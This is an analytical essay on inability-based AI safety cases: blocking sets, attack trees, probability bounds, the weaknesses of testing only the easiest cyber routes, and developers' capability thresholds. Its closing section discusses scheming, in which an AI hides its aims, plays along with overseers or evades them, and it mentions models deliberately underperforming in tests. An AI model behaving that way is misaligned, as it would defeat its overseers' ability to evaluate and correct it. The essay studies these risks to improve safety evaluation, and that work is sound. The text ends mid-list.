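# Ruling Out AI Harms by Showing That a Necessary Capability Is Missing

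## What it means to rule out a harm by a missing capability

Companies that build large AI models often defend releasing a new one by arguing that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe. The more careful versions of this defence start from the harm. Analysts take an outcome such as an attack with a biological weapon, list the ways somebody could cause it, work out what knowledge, skill and materials each one requires, and test whether the model can supply the hard parts. If every way requires something that the attacker lacks and the model cannot provide, that attacker will not cause that harm with that model. Safety engineers and computer security specialists reasoned in much the same way long before anyone applied the method to AI. In AI, it applies mostly to misuse, where a person means to do damage and the model assists.

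Developers still reason this way in 2026. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares developers' danger thresholds, OpenAI framed its biological and cyber tests of GPT-5.5 as ruling out "Critical", the top tier of its risk framework. Anthropic stated that Opus 4.7 does not pass the threshold for significantly helping groups such as expert-backed teams make chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did.

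### One case where physics settles the matter

The clearest example comes from nuclear weapons. *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains that all nuclear weapons, including modern ones that add fusion, use fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Only a few isotopes, chiefly of uranium and plutonium, are fissile, meaning they can sustain fission. Graham Allison, then director of Harvard's Belfer Center, drew the consequence for terrorism in his newspaper essay *Preventable Nightmare*: "no highly enriched uranium or plutonium, no nuclear explosion, no nuclear terrorism."

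The claim that a group cannot build a nuclear bomb without fissile material is strong because it covers every bomb design, including designs nobody has thought of yet, so an analyst need not list them. It also doesn't depend on what the group knows, and knowledge is what a language model is best placed to provide. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Case Lackner and Kara (2025) think it possible that a non-state group could build a crude device from information that is already public. If they are right, access to the material is the main obstacle, and a better-informed group still could not build a bomb without it.

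A model cannot supply plutonium, but it might help someone steal it. Case Lackner and Kara therefore ask whether a model could help an attacker get past the security measures around the material. The experts they convened expected a model to help most with choosing a target and planning, because the public record on civilian nuclear sites is too large and technical for most people to exploit unaided. But they thought an attacker would probably still need physical access to the highest-risk facilities. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a research update from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that nuclear security experts put theft of weapons-usable material and sabotage that causes a massive release of radiation from a facility at the top of their list of outcomes. Sabotage requires neither a bomb nor stolen material, so a lack of fissile material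 rules out a nuclear explosion but not a radiological disaster.

Few of the harms that worry AI developers are constrained by anything like this law. Allison contrasted nuclear terrorism, a "finite challenge", with bioterrorism, and the Frontier Model Forum likewise says the nuclear domain has inherent physical barriers that biosecurity and cybersecurity lack. When an analyst claims that a bioweapon maker must have hands-on laboratory skill, or that an intruder must be able to find new software flaws, the claim rests on how people have done such things so far. That experience can be good evidence, but it is weaker than a law of nature, particularly when the question is what a new kind of tool might change.

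### The terms of the argument

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an argument, set out in explicit steps and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Builders of nuclear plants and aircraft have long written them. The developer starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe and has to argue otherwise. The developer therefore has to explain why the test results show that the system is safe enough, not just list them.

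One such explanation is an inability argument, which holds that the system could not cause the harm even with no safeguards in place. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, illustrate it with a diamond and a would-be robber. One might trust that the diamond is safe because the robber is in jail, or because the robber does not steal. An inability argument is like pointing out that the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, found that developers were relying primarily on arguments of this type.

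"The model cannot cause harm" is too vague to test, so analysts narrow it with risk models. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which gives a worked template for cyber risks, builds each risk model from a threat actor, a means of harm and a target. In one, a technical non-expert finds and exploits vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Uplift is what the model adds to what that person could do without it. The paper makes uplift testable by ranking actors in tiers. The model "cannot uplift" the non-expert if the non-expert, working with it, does not reach the level of the next tier up, a cybersecurity apprentice.

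To find out whether a model lacks a dangerous capability, testers run capability evaluations, which measure whether, and how well, it can do a specified task. Asking a model and a volunteer to make a pathogen would be dangerous, so testers use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises whose results should track the real ability. Clymer and colleagues mention questions about bioweapon development as an example. An evaluation by itself produces only a score. *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that people who use capability evaluations to show that a system is safe are implicitly making an inability argument.

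### Routes, capabilities and blocking sets

The logic comes from trees of ANDs and ORs. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) introduced the computer security version, using a physical safe as its example. An attacker can open the safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting it open, or arranging beforehand for a faulty installation. These are alternatives, so they are joined by an OR. Some alternatives have parts that the attacker needs together, and these are joined by an AND. For example, to learn the combination by eavesdropping, the attacker must listen in and get the owner to say it aloud. Schneier labels each item possible or impossible, working up the tree. An OR is impossible only if all its branches are impossible, while an AND is impossible if any of its parts is.

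When an attack tree is applied to a harm from AI, each alternative is a route to the harm, and the things a route needs together are its capabilities. Getting hold of a material counts as a capability here. A route is closed if any one of its capabilities is missing, but the harm is ruled out only if every route is closed. In Schneier's example tree for a safe, two attacks remain possible, cutting it open and bribing the owner for the combination, so the safe is vulnerable even if picking the lock is hopeless.

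To rule out a harm, analysts only need to show that an actor lacks every capability in a blocking set, a set of capabilities such that every listed route to the harm needs at least one of them. Suppose an analyst lists three routes. Route 1 needs capabilities A and B, route 2 needs B and C, and route 3 needs C and D. No single capability is needed for all three routes, but B and C together form a blocking set. An actor who lacks both cannot complete any of the routes, however good that actor is at A and D, so the analyst does not need to test A and D.

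Ruling out a harm by a missing capability is the mirror image of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that Bell Labs developed in the 1960s for a ballistic missile. The top of a fault tree is a system failure, and the leaves are broken components. Ruijters and Stoelinga, in their survey *Fault Tree Analysis*, define a cut set as a set of components that can together cause the system to fail. A cut set with no unnecessary components corresponds to a route. Engineers look for components whose soundness guarantees that the system works, while safety analysts look for capabilities whose absence guarantees that the attack fails. However, engineers know the parts of the machine they are analysing, whereas analysts of AI misuse are modelling people who are motivated to look for a branch missing from the tree.

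### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

Writers on AI risk often call the capabilities in such a set bottlenecks, but the word has two meanings. A bottleneck can be a necessary capability, without which nobody can complete the route, or a step that is slow, costly or hard but that a determined actor could get through or around. The Frontier Model Forum's update uses both meanings. It describes access to high-quality nuclear material as the "principal bottleneck" for a malicious actor, which is the first sense. A page earlier, the experts list ways in which AI could erode "long-standing security bottlenecks", such as the labour of piecing together scattered public information about a facility, which was always possible but tedious.

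The logic of ANDs and ORs requires the strict sense. Schneier illustrates the loose sense by replacing "possible" and "impossible" on his tree with prices. The price of an AND is the sum of its parts, and the price of an OR is that of its cheapest branch. The cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. Paying that person better might raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, but the cost of getting in would rise only to $60,000, because the attacker would switch to threats. The higher pay gives some protection but leaves every route open. Similarly, an analyst who shows that a capability is a bottleneck in the loose sense has shown that the harm is harder to cause, which may well matter, but has not ruled it out.

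### What "missing" means when a person is involved

In a misuse case, claiming that a capability is missing means claiming both that the actor lacks it without the model and that the model cannot supply it. Tests of the model provide evidence only about the second claim.

The argument fails if the actor already has the capability that the model lacks. Suppose route 1 needs A and B, and careful testing shows that the model is useless at B. If the actor learned B at work years ago and was missing only A, which the model explains very well, the actor can now complete route 1, even though the test on B was accurate. A risk model therefore has to name an actor, because the same gaps in the model's capabilities can block a novice but leave a trained professional missing only one capability, which the model supplies.

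The second half needs a broad reading of "supply". A model can supply a capability by explaining it, by doing the task itself, or by helping the actor get it from somewhere else, as in theft from a nuclear site. A test of whether the model can explain something covers only the first of these.

### Putting a number on the argument

The discussion so far has treated everything as either possible or impossible, but evidence comes in degrees. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as true once someone has supported it. They suggest assigning probabilities to the claims and carrying them through the structure. The calculation is short for a blocking set.

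Let P(c) be the probability that the actor has capability c with the model's help, including the chance that the actor had it anyway. Let r be the unlisted-route risk, the probability that the harm comes about by a route missing from the list. If the harm happens, it happens either by an unlisted route, with probability r, or by a listed one. If it happens by a listed route, the actor had every capability on that route, and by definition at least one of those belongs to the blocking set. So the harm can come by a listed route only if the actor has at least one capability in the set, and the probability of having at least one of several things is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Writing K for the blocking set:

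$$P(\text{harm}) \le \sum_{c \in K} P(c) + r$$

For the three routes above, we can use B and C as the blocking set. Suppose the analysts estimate from testing and expert judgement that P(B) is 0.02 and P(C) is 0.03, and they put r at 0.05. The probability of harm is then at most 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.10.

This is an upper bound, and the true figure may be much lower. The calculation counts the harm as done once the actor has B, but the actor would still need A, would have to make the attempt, and might fail. Multiplying the probabilities gives a tighter bound if A and B are independent. In that case, if P(A) is 0.1 and P(B) is 0.02, the probability for route 1 is at most 0.002. But A and B may not be independent, because they can share a source. Ruijters and Stoelinga's running example is a computer with two redundant processing units, whose computing subsystem fails only if both units do.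 Both draw on the same power supply, so one fault there disables both. Similarly, an experienced accomplice or a sufficiently good model might give an attacker both A and B. The sum is worth using despite its looseness because it holds however the capabilities are related.

The choice of blocking set matters too. A and C would also close all three routes, as would B and D. But if A is common knowledge, with a probability of 0.4, the set of A and C gives a ceiling of 0.48, which is valid but nearly useless. Analysts will prefer whichever set gives the smallest sum. They should be a little wary of that preference, since a capability can look rare because the test for it was poor. Goemans and colleagues list a related weakness of their template, which is that evaluators may have incentives to choose tasks the model does badly on.

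Testing B and C cannot bring the ceiling below the last term, r, because those tests give no information about routes that do not use B or C. If the developer runs better tests and halves both P(B) and P(C), the ceiling falls from 0.10 to 0.075. Proving that the actor can never have B or C would lower it only to 0.05, the value of r. Cutting r from 0.05 to 0.02 without changing the tests would lower the ceiling to 0.07, a larger reduction than halving both tested terms.

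How much this matters depends on what level of risk is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% over a deployment period as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. In a sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues call a system unacceptable if its chance of causing an event that kills a thousand people is one in ten million per year or higher. Both figures are illustrations, but an unlisted-route risk of 0.05 is 50 times the first and, taken as a yearly figure, half a million times the second. To meet thresholds like these with an inability argument alone, a developer has to justify a very small r without help from the evaluation results.

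Some published formulas leave the term out. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives expected harm as a sum over the leaves of an attack tree, with each leaf's probability multiplied by the size of its harm. A route that nobody drew has no leaf, so the formula in effect sets the risk from unlisted routes to zero. That is right for nuclear explosions, because all routes, including unlisted ones, physically require fissile material. Fissile material is therefore a blocking set with one member, r is zero, and the ceiling is the probability that the actor gets the material. The Frontier Model Forum's update draws a corresponding practical conclusion, that it may make more sense to concentrate on the security of nuclear facilities and materials than on the capabilities of AI models.

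### Three premises

Outside such cases, the bound is only as good as three premises.

The first is necessity, meaning that each listed route must really need the capability whose absence is supposed to block it. If an actor can buy the product of B ready-made, hire somebody who has B, or find a more ordinary method that avoids it, then route 1 has a variant that needs only A, and the blocking set of B and C no longer blocks every route. This variant counts as another unlisted route, so its probability belongs in r. It needs a different kind of check from other unlisted routes, though, because an analyst can look for it by taking a known step and asking what else could achieve the same result.

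The second is completeness, the premise that the list of routes leaves out nothing that matters. Clymer and colleagues accept that the people who draw up the list will inevitably miss some routes, and ask only that they be "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers at finding them. Goemans and colleagues suspect that dealing with this kind of uncertainty is the core challenge for AI safety cases.

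The third premise is that testers have correctly measured the capability's absence. One success is enough to show that a model has a capability, but a failure may mean that the model is incapable, that testers prompted it badly or left out tools an attacker would have added, or that the model deliberately underperformed. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers to train the model on human demonstrations of the task before concluding that it cannot do it, though they note that even this can fail for reasons researchers do not understand well. Testers also have to convert scores into the P(c) in the bound. Balesni and colleagues propose drawing a capability graph, which shows how capabilities depend on one another, attaching test tasks to it, and combining the results into one probability that the model has the capability at the top. For misuse, the relevant probability is that a person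 working with the model has the capability, which can be higher.

These uncertainties matter less when a model falls far short of the capability threshold. Clymer and colleagues think it unlikely that GPT-2, an early and weak language model, could cause a catastrophe, and measurement errors would have to be enormous to change that conclusion. The AI Security Institute holds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold, because doubts about the tests, the threshold and the model's honesty under testing begin to matter. For stronger systems, it expects developers to rely on safeguards as well, though the case for the safeguards will usually include some claim about what the model cannot do.

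## The case for ruling out harm by testing the easiest routes

Testing every route to a serious cyberattack would take too long. The fullest published example of an inability argument is the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. It ranks threat actors in seven tiers, from a non-technical novice to a well-resourced nation state. It also gives three examples of a means of harm (finding and exploiting software flaws, targeted phishing, and writing malware) and defines three classes of target. Those alone make 7 × 3 × 3 = 63 risk models, and each would need its own test tasks and measurements of what people can do without AI.

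Their answer is to concentrate on the easiest routes. They argue that a model that cannot help an attacker along those is unlikely to be a serious concern on the others. The AI Security Institute, whose staff co-wrote the template, expects the approach to work well in areas besides cyber.

### From a claim about risk to a test score

The template is a tree of claims. The top claim is too broad to test, so each level below replaces it with narrower claims until a test result can support them. Goemans and colleagues mostly use two kinds of step. A decomposition splits a claim into parts and adds a side-claim that the parts cover the whole. A substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar that is easier to check, and adds a side-claim that the two are similar enough. The side-claims are usually the best place to start a critique, since the test scores at the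 bottom are the easiest part to get right.

The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues put no number on "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet evaluate numerical risk thresholds for these systems reliably, and that tying test scores to a number would suggest more rigour than exists. The next level separates conventional attacks, which use techniques that security specialists already see and understand, from novel attacks, which the developer watches for after release.

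The template then divides conventional attacks into risk models, and the rest of it follows the one in which a technical non-expert attacks critical national infrastructure, such as energy, water or telecommunications. A technical non-expert, such as a data analyst or an engineer, has some technical background but little or no knowledge of security. The next tier up, cybersecurity apprentices, consists of people with one to three years of professional experience, less-skilled hackers for hire, and opportunistic criminals. Goemans and colleagues give both tiers the same resources: up to $1,000, several weeks, commercial AI models and basic AI tools. The two tiers therefore differ only in skill, which the model would have to supply.

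A developer should identify every risk model that would be unacceptable and then evaluate "at least" the easiest of them, meaning those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. Identifying the unacceptable ones comes first because the easiest cyberattack overall might be a crude scam against one person, which most people would not count as a catastrophe. This may be why the template's example pairs a weak attacker with an important target.

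The next step is to substitute proxy tasks, in this case capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. A computer can score these by checking whether the player found the string. The template has one set of challenges for discovering flaws and another for exploiting them. The discovery tasks range from finding a known flaw with the help of a short description, to flaws that existing software tools can already detect, to complex new flaws that those tools miss.

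To interpret the scores, testers need to know how people in each tier do on the same tasks with only an internet search. Suppose that non-experts solve 15% of the discovery tasks, apprentices solve 40%, and a non-expert working with the model solves 25%. The model has helped, but not enough to bring the non-expert up to the apprentices' level, so in the template's sense it "cannot uplift" this person. A score of 45% would defeat the claim. Goemans and colleagues prefer to establish these baselines by experiment, or failing that, by asking experts for estimates. They acknowledge that volunteers in a study may not have the motivation or the practical constraints of real attackers, and that the shortage of reliable data on human uplift makes an inability argument less credible.

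The template has a separate claim for each of the two sets of tasks, which is sensible because an attacker may need only one of the two skills. For example, someone who exploits a published flaw does not have to discover one.

Testers can then run the tasks in several settings. The model may work alone, with hints from a tester, or with volunteers who use it through a chat window. One setting is rarely enough, because a person with some technical skill could build an agent, a program that lets the model take actions by itself, and might get better results that way than by chatting with the model. Finally, the developer reports the scores and argues that the testers drew out as much ability as the risk model requires. Goemans and colleagues think that limited effort may be enough when the threat actor is unsophisticated. For a sophisticated actor, testers would have to refine the prompts,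 give the model tools and train it on worked examples until further effort brought little improvement.

### Why failing the easy routes should settle the hard ones

The argument depends most on the inference from the easiest risk models to all the others. The AI Security Institute puts it most plainly, saying that a system that fails at the easiest risky actions will very probably fail at harder ones too. The template also treats this inference as probable rather than certain.

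One attraction of this premise is that developers can test the easy routes well. Goemans and colleagues point out that a nation state may own data that the testers lack, such as a private database of software flaws, and could use it to get more out of a model than the testers did. Developers cannot recreate such data in a laboratory. Recruiting some data analysts and giving them a model for a few weeks is far more feasible. Under the premise, evidence about the data analysts can also serve as evidence about the nation state.

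Testing the easiest routes first also fits how people learn. A child who cannot yet add does not need to be tested on calculus. If security skill works the same way, beginners are the easiest people to help, and there is little point in testing whether a model that is useless to them would be useful to a specialist.

The reasoning can be made exact. Number the tiers from 1, the novice, to 7, the well-resourced nation state, so that the non-expert is at 2 and the apprentice at 3. Suppose that skill is a single quantity, and that one scale measures it in both people and models. Suppose also that a person at level *a*, working with a model at level *m*, performs at whichever level is higher:

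$$\text{joint level} = \max(a, m)$$

If tests show that a non-expert with the model stays below level 3, then *m* must be below 3. Everyone from the apprentice upwards is already at level 3 or more, so for them the maximum of *a* and *m* is *a*, and the model adds nothing. Testing non-experts is therefore enough to rule out any gain for the actors above them. The model might still raise a novice to the level of a non-expert, but if non-experts cannot cause the harm, the novice still could not cause it.

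This is a strong result from one experiment, and it depends on all three assumptions. There must be a single order of difficulty, so that anyone who can manage a hard route can also manage an easier one. That order must be the same for models as for people. And a person and a model working together must do no better than the better of the two would alone. A developer doesn't have to believe that any of these assumptions holds exactly, but the further they are from the truth, the less the developer can infer from the easy tests about the other routes.

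The first assumption is roughly right for people, since somebody who can find a new flaw in well-defended software has usually spent years on simpler problems. But a language model learns from a huge amount of text and code, and that process doesn't guarantee that it will master beginner tasks before expert ones.

Developers face a similar problem when they compare models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a quick method in which a developer treats a new model as safe because it scores below an older model that the developer has already judged safe. This method assumes that models can be ranked in a single order, just as testing the easiest routes assumes that routes can. The report acknowledges that the ranking can fail. Two models may do equally well on general tests although one has improved in a narrow area that matters for risk. A model with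 a new way of assisting laboratory work may need a thorough assessment even if its general scores are below those of the best models.

### A model with uneven skills

An invented case shows how the premise can fail. Suppose cyberattacks require only two skills, reading code to find flaws and following a long procedure without losing track, each scored from 0 to 10. An easy route uses published weaknesses, so it needs little insight but many steps in the right order. It requires a score of 3 in code reading and 4 in procedure. A hard route depends on a flaw nobody has found yet, but is short once the attacker has found it. It requires 8 in code reading and only 2 in procedure.

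| Who attempts it | Code reading | Procedure | Easy route (3, 4) | Hard route (8, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | 1 | 2 | fails | fails |
| Apprentice | 3 | 4 | succeeds | fails |
| Practitioner | 5 | 6 | succeeds | fails |
| Expert | 9 | 7 | succeeds | succeeds |
| Model alone | 9 | 2 | fails | succeeds |
| Non-expert with the model | 9 | 2 | fails | succeeds |

Among the four people, everyone who can complete the hard route can also complete the easy one, so a security specialist who had only watched people would have no reason to doubt this ranking of the routes. The ranking fails for a non-expert who has the model's help. This person still can't complete the easy route, which an apprentice can manage, so a test of that route would show no uplift. But they can now complete a route that only the expert could complete before.

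The failure on the easy route was informative, but about one skill only. It showed that the person and the model together have less than 4 for procedure. That would close the hard route if the hard route needed at least 4 for procedure, but it needs 2. To put it generally, let *d*<sub>E</sub>(*s*) and *d*<sub>H</sub>(*s*) be the levels of skill *s* that the easy and the hard route require, and let *t*(*s*) be the level that the person and the model reach together. If skill *s* is what stopped them on the easy route, they will fail the hard route too whenever

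$$t(s) < d_E(s) \le d_H(s)$$

So the premise is that every harder route needs at least as much of whichever skill stopped the model on the easy routes. This is the blocking set again, with skill levels as its members. An analyst who relies on this premise assumes that the missing skill blocks the hard routes, instead of listing those routes and checking.

The template would probably catch this model because Goemans and colleagues score discovery separately from exploitation. A model with a 9 for code reading would do far better than the apprentices on the discovery tasks, so the claim that it cannot uplift anyone in discovery would fail. A developer who averaged the two scores, or who only checked whether volunteers completed the easy route from start to finish, would miss this. But separate scoring helps only with the skills that somebody tests. If the hard route required knowledge of some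 unusual industrial equipment and none of the easy routes did, the scores would not reveal the risk.

With a small change to the example, separate tests of the hard route could miss the danger too. Suppose the hard route needs 5 for procedure instead of 2. The non-expert with the model now fails both routes, and so does the model by itself. But the practitioner, who has 6 for procedure, can use the model's 9 for code reading to complete the hard route, which neither could complete alone. An experiment with non-experts would find no problem, even if it included the hard route.

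This matters because, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), developers' frameworks mostly concentrate on low-skilled attackers. They generally don't discuss thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may be able to do the greatest harm. The report suggests two possible reasons, that skilled groups may get less immediate value from AI tools and that they may pay more attention to international norms. The first reason would follow if there were a single order of difficulty. It is plausible if the model is worse than the specialist at everything, but much less plausible if the model is better at even one thing the specialist needs.

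The tiers contribute to the blind spot. Goemans and colleagues define uplift as reaching a higher tier, so a model can never uplift a well-resourced nation state, which is already at the top. An apprentice who uses a model to attack a hundred targets instead of one also gets no uplift, because they stay in the same tier. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this second gap and call for a framework that also covers larger and more frequent attacks.

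An attacker could also fill the gap with another model. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report describes a hypothetical pair of models, one good at generating ideas but bad at implementing them, and the other with the opposite strengths. In the example above, neither the first model nor a second one with 1 for code reading and 5 for procedure would get the non-expert through the easy route alone, but the two together would. Each developer could test its own model carefully and correctly find that it fails the easy route, yet an attacker with both models could still succeed.

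None of this shows how often real models fail tasks that people find easy but pass tasks that people find hard. Testers could measure this by running models already on the market on safe tasks of both kinds. Goemans and colleagues propose a related tool, prediction evaluations, to support the test tasks. The evaluations measure how well someone can forecast whether test results will carry over to untested conditions, and they would suit the easiest-route premise just as well.

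To support the choice of risk models, they also ask for risk modelling by authoritative third parties or outside validation of the developer's own. Security experts can say which attacks are hard for people, but they have had much less chance to learn what is hard for models.

How much to trust the premise therefore depends on the model. If a model scores near the bottom on every skill, it could be dangerous on a hard route only if its abilities were extraordinarily uneven, so testing the easiest routes is a reasonable way to save effort. But when a model matches specialists in some skills and fails at others, its failures on the easy routes are weak evidence that it would fail on the hard ones.

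### The objections that the template anticipates

Goemans and colleagues list defeaters for their claims, meaning reasons a claim might fail, and suggest mitigations for several of them. For risk models, the defeater is that governments sometimes keep methods of attack secret for national security reasons, so a developer may leave out a risk model because it has never heard of the method. They suggest that developers work with government, especially national cybersecurity authorities, to mitigate this.

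Secrecy is a problem for this method. A developer who tests the easiest routes has to know which routes are easiest, and a secret route might be easier than any on the public list. An official who knows about it could tell the developer that the list is incomplete. But outsiders who read the safety case would have to take the official's word for it, and much of the purpose of a safety case is to give an argument that anyone can check.

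One defeater at the level of test tasks is that the people choosing them may be tempted to pick tasks the model does badly on, perhaps because of commercial pressure to release it. Another is that skills can interact, so adding up scores within or between sets of tasks may not capture everything the model can do in the real world. Goemans and colleagues propose that outsiders validate the choice of tasks and thresholds, or that the choice follow a shared standard for test tasks.

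Outside validation is a good answer to the first of these, but the validator has to check the choice of routes as well as the tasks. A developer who wants a favourable result can get one by choosing as "easiest" a route that happens to need the model's weakest skill, even if every task for that route is fair. To object, the validator would need an independent view of which routes are likely to be easiest for the model, rather than for a person.

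Two further defeaters are that some actors have reasons to keep their improvements to a model secret, and that nation states may have better training data than the testers. Either could lead testers to underestimate what the model can do. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend conservative thresholds, low enough that somewhat better performance in the real world would still not be dangerous. With the invented figures above, the limit might be 30% instead of the apprentices' 40%. Conservative thresholds help if testers underestimated a skill they measured, but not if they didn't measure the skill at all.

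None of the defeaters they list targets the easiest-route premise. But they say the field needs a more systematic way to find defeaters and rank them by importance, and a full safety case built on the template would have to rank a challenge to that premise near the top.

### How developers derive thresholds from routes

Google DeepMind uses similar reasoning to decide which capabilities to look for. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a procedure for managing severe risks from its models. The framework centres on critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no measures against it. The company identifies and analyses the "main foreseeable paths" through which a model could cause severe harm, then defines the critical levels as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model must have to do so.

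The method has hardly changed since the first version of Google DeepMind's framework. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced that version, it described looking for the minimal level of capability that a model needs "to play a role in causing such harm". *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* referred to the "main paths" to harm. The second version, from February 2025, included the word "foreseeable" and a note that the company had chosen its levels to be conservative. The current wording comes from version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, which was still the latest on the company's web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, in late July 2026.

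The levels support an inability argument when Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model. If a model has reached none of them, the company deems its risk acceptable, "because it should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the severe scenarios. The word "minimal" corresponds to "easiest" in the template. If a threshold is set at the least capability a route requires, a model will reach it before gaining any greater capability, so a model below the threshold cannot complete a more demanding version of the same route.

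That works within one route, but different routes may not share a single minimal set of capabilities. If route 1 needs A and B, and route 2 needs B and C, neither set contains the other. A single threshold for all cyberattacks therefore has to trigger as soon as a model has every capability in either set.

The framework has one critical level for cyber, which a model reaches when it "provides sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm on a severe scale. This level describes a result, and the framework does not list the capabilities that would produce it, although the level is supposed to be derived from them. The company says it has developed specific scenarios for each field, but outsiders cannot check that nothing is missing without seeing those scenarios.

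The framework does include a safety margin. Google DeepMind sets the alert thresholds for its early warning evaluations slightly below the critical levels, so that a fast-improving model doesn't cross a critical level unnoticed between assessments. Like the template's conservative thresholds, this margin guards against misjudging how far a known skill has progressed.

Its level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is more explicit about attackers. It applies the easiest-route premise to them by referring to actors with low to medium resources, who the company thinks are likely to gain the most.

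Other companies' thresholds differ in how much they depend on the premise. The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 report lists the cyber thresholds of six member firms as of January 2026. It finds that most concern whether a model can significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out a whole attack by itself. In the report's list, only Amazon and Microsoft specify how skilled the attacker is. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled person with about an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations. Microsoft's highest level covers low-skilled actors, but also well-resourced experts who use a model to develop new strategies against hardened targets. The invented practitioner is closer to those experts than to the low-skilled actors. OpenAI's "High" level includes removing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, so it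 can capture the increase in volume that the tiers in the template miss.

According to the report, developers set such thresholds by choosing a severe outcome, describing the attack chain (the stages a cyberattack usually passes through), and looking for stages where help from AI would be "necessary or significantly advantageous". An inability argument can use only the stages where that help is necessary, which matches the strict sense of "bottleneck". Google DeepMind's study of attack chains uses the loose sense and treats bottlenecks as costs.

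The Forum recommends testing harder routes as well as the easiest ones, by checking whether a model does significantly better than other available resources at five tasks: planning an attack, discovering a flaw unknown to the defenders, developing complex malware, gaining further access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without human help. Only the first is within easy reach of a beginner. The Forum asks developers to consider the five together because no single test is likely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would.

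Testing the hard tasks directly saves less effort than testing only the easiest routes. But it would let a developer notice a model that is very good at finding unknown flaws and yet fails to follow a routine procedure, provided that the tests measure the two abilities separately.

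## The case for testing one capability that every route needs

Analysts who test the easiest routes or the hardest tasks must first list the routes. They could instead look for one capability that every route to the harm requires, and test only that. If the model lacks it, no route is open, including those the analysts never thought of. The capability would be a blocking set with one member, as fissile material is for nuclear explosions.

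The main attempt to do this for AI concerns scheming. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, published in November 2024, defines scheming as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals that its developers did not intend, meaning that it hides its aims or abilities from its overseers and follows a plan with several steps. Earlier writers used the word for behavior during training, while this definition covers the system's whole life.

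Testing route by route works poorly for scheming. Balesni and colleagues describe seven ways scheming could end in disaster, but only as examples. A scheming system might poison its successor's training data, misreport the results of safety research, persuade a company's leaders to loosen safety testing, or release a pathogen. A developer would have to test programming, persuasion, laboratory knowledge and more to cover these routes. But in each example the system has to work out that it should hide what it is doing, and the proposal is to test for that ability.

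### Three probabilities multiplied

Balesni and colleagues write the risk as a product:

$$P(\text{harm from scheming}) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{unacceptable outcome} \mid \text{will scheme})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The product covers training and use inside the company as well as public release, because some harm could happen before anyone outside has access to the system.

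No probability is greater than 1, so the product cannot exceed any of its factors. If the probability that the system can scheme is 0.001, the risk is at most 0.001, even if a system with the ability would certainly scheme and succeed. That would meet the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. A developer who could show that the probability is this low would not need to know anything about the system's goals or the damage it could do.

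This is attractive because the other two factors are hard to estimate. Balesni and colleagues think the science of showing that a system has the right goals is too young for a safety case to rest on it. Two years later, developers still could not guarantee that their systems would always behave as intended, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute.

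To show that a scheming system could do no serious damage, a developer would again have to go route by route, testing the system for every dangerous capability it might use. Besides the usual biological and cyber skills, Balesni and colleagues include sabotaging AI systems, manipulating AI research, and persuading people in powerful positions to take extreme actions. The developer could instead argue that control measures would stop the system, but that would be an argument about safeguards rather than inability.

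Balesni and colleagues offer the product as a way to organise the reasoning. They do not expect anyone to fill it in with reliable numbers, because they think current methods would very likely produce miscalibrated ones.

### What a system needs in order to scheme

Every route requires "scheming reasoning", the basic ability to come up with scheming as a strategy and carry it out in at least some settings. Balesni and colleagues consider it a prerequisite for all harmful behaviour from scheming systems. Their definition supposes that the system has a goal and a strong incentive to scheme for it. The system must be able to realise that somebody with opposing goals can use some kind of oversight to affect whether it achieves its goal. It must also realise that it should play along for the time being, evade or disempower the overseers, or change what the overseers want, and then act on that.

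Scheming reasoning can be drawn as a tree with an AND at the top and an OR underneath. A system that cannot recognise that it has an overseer with different aims lacks scheming reasoning, so testers can stop there. If the system can recognise this, testers have to show that it fails at all three responses, because recognition plus any one of them is enough for scheming reasoning.

An inability claim can also be limited to one setting. Some systems can reason at length only by writing out intermediate steps, so a developer might argue that such a system cannot scheme in a product that does not let it write them. The developer would need a new argument to use the same system in a different product.

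### From a capability graph to a probability

According to Balesni and colleagues, most tests for dangerous capabilities follow a four-step procedure:

1. Testers draw a capability graph. Each point is a capability, and each arrow shows that one capability depends on another or influences it. The arrows never lead round in a circle.
2. They design a task suite, a set of tasks that each measure one or more of the capabilities.
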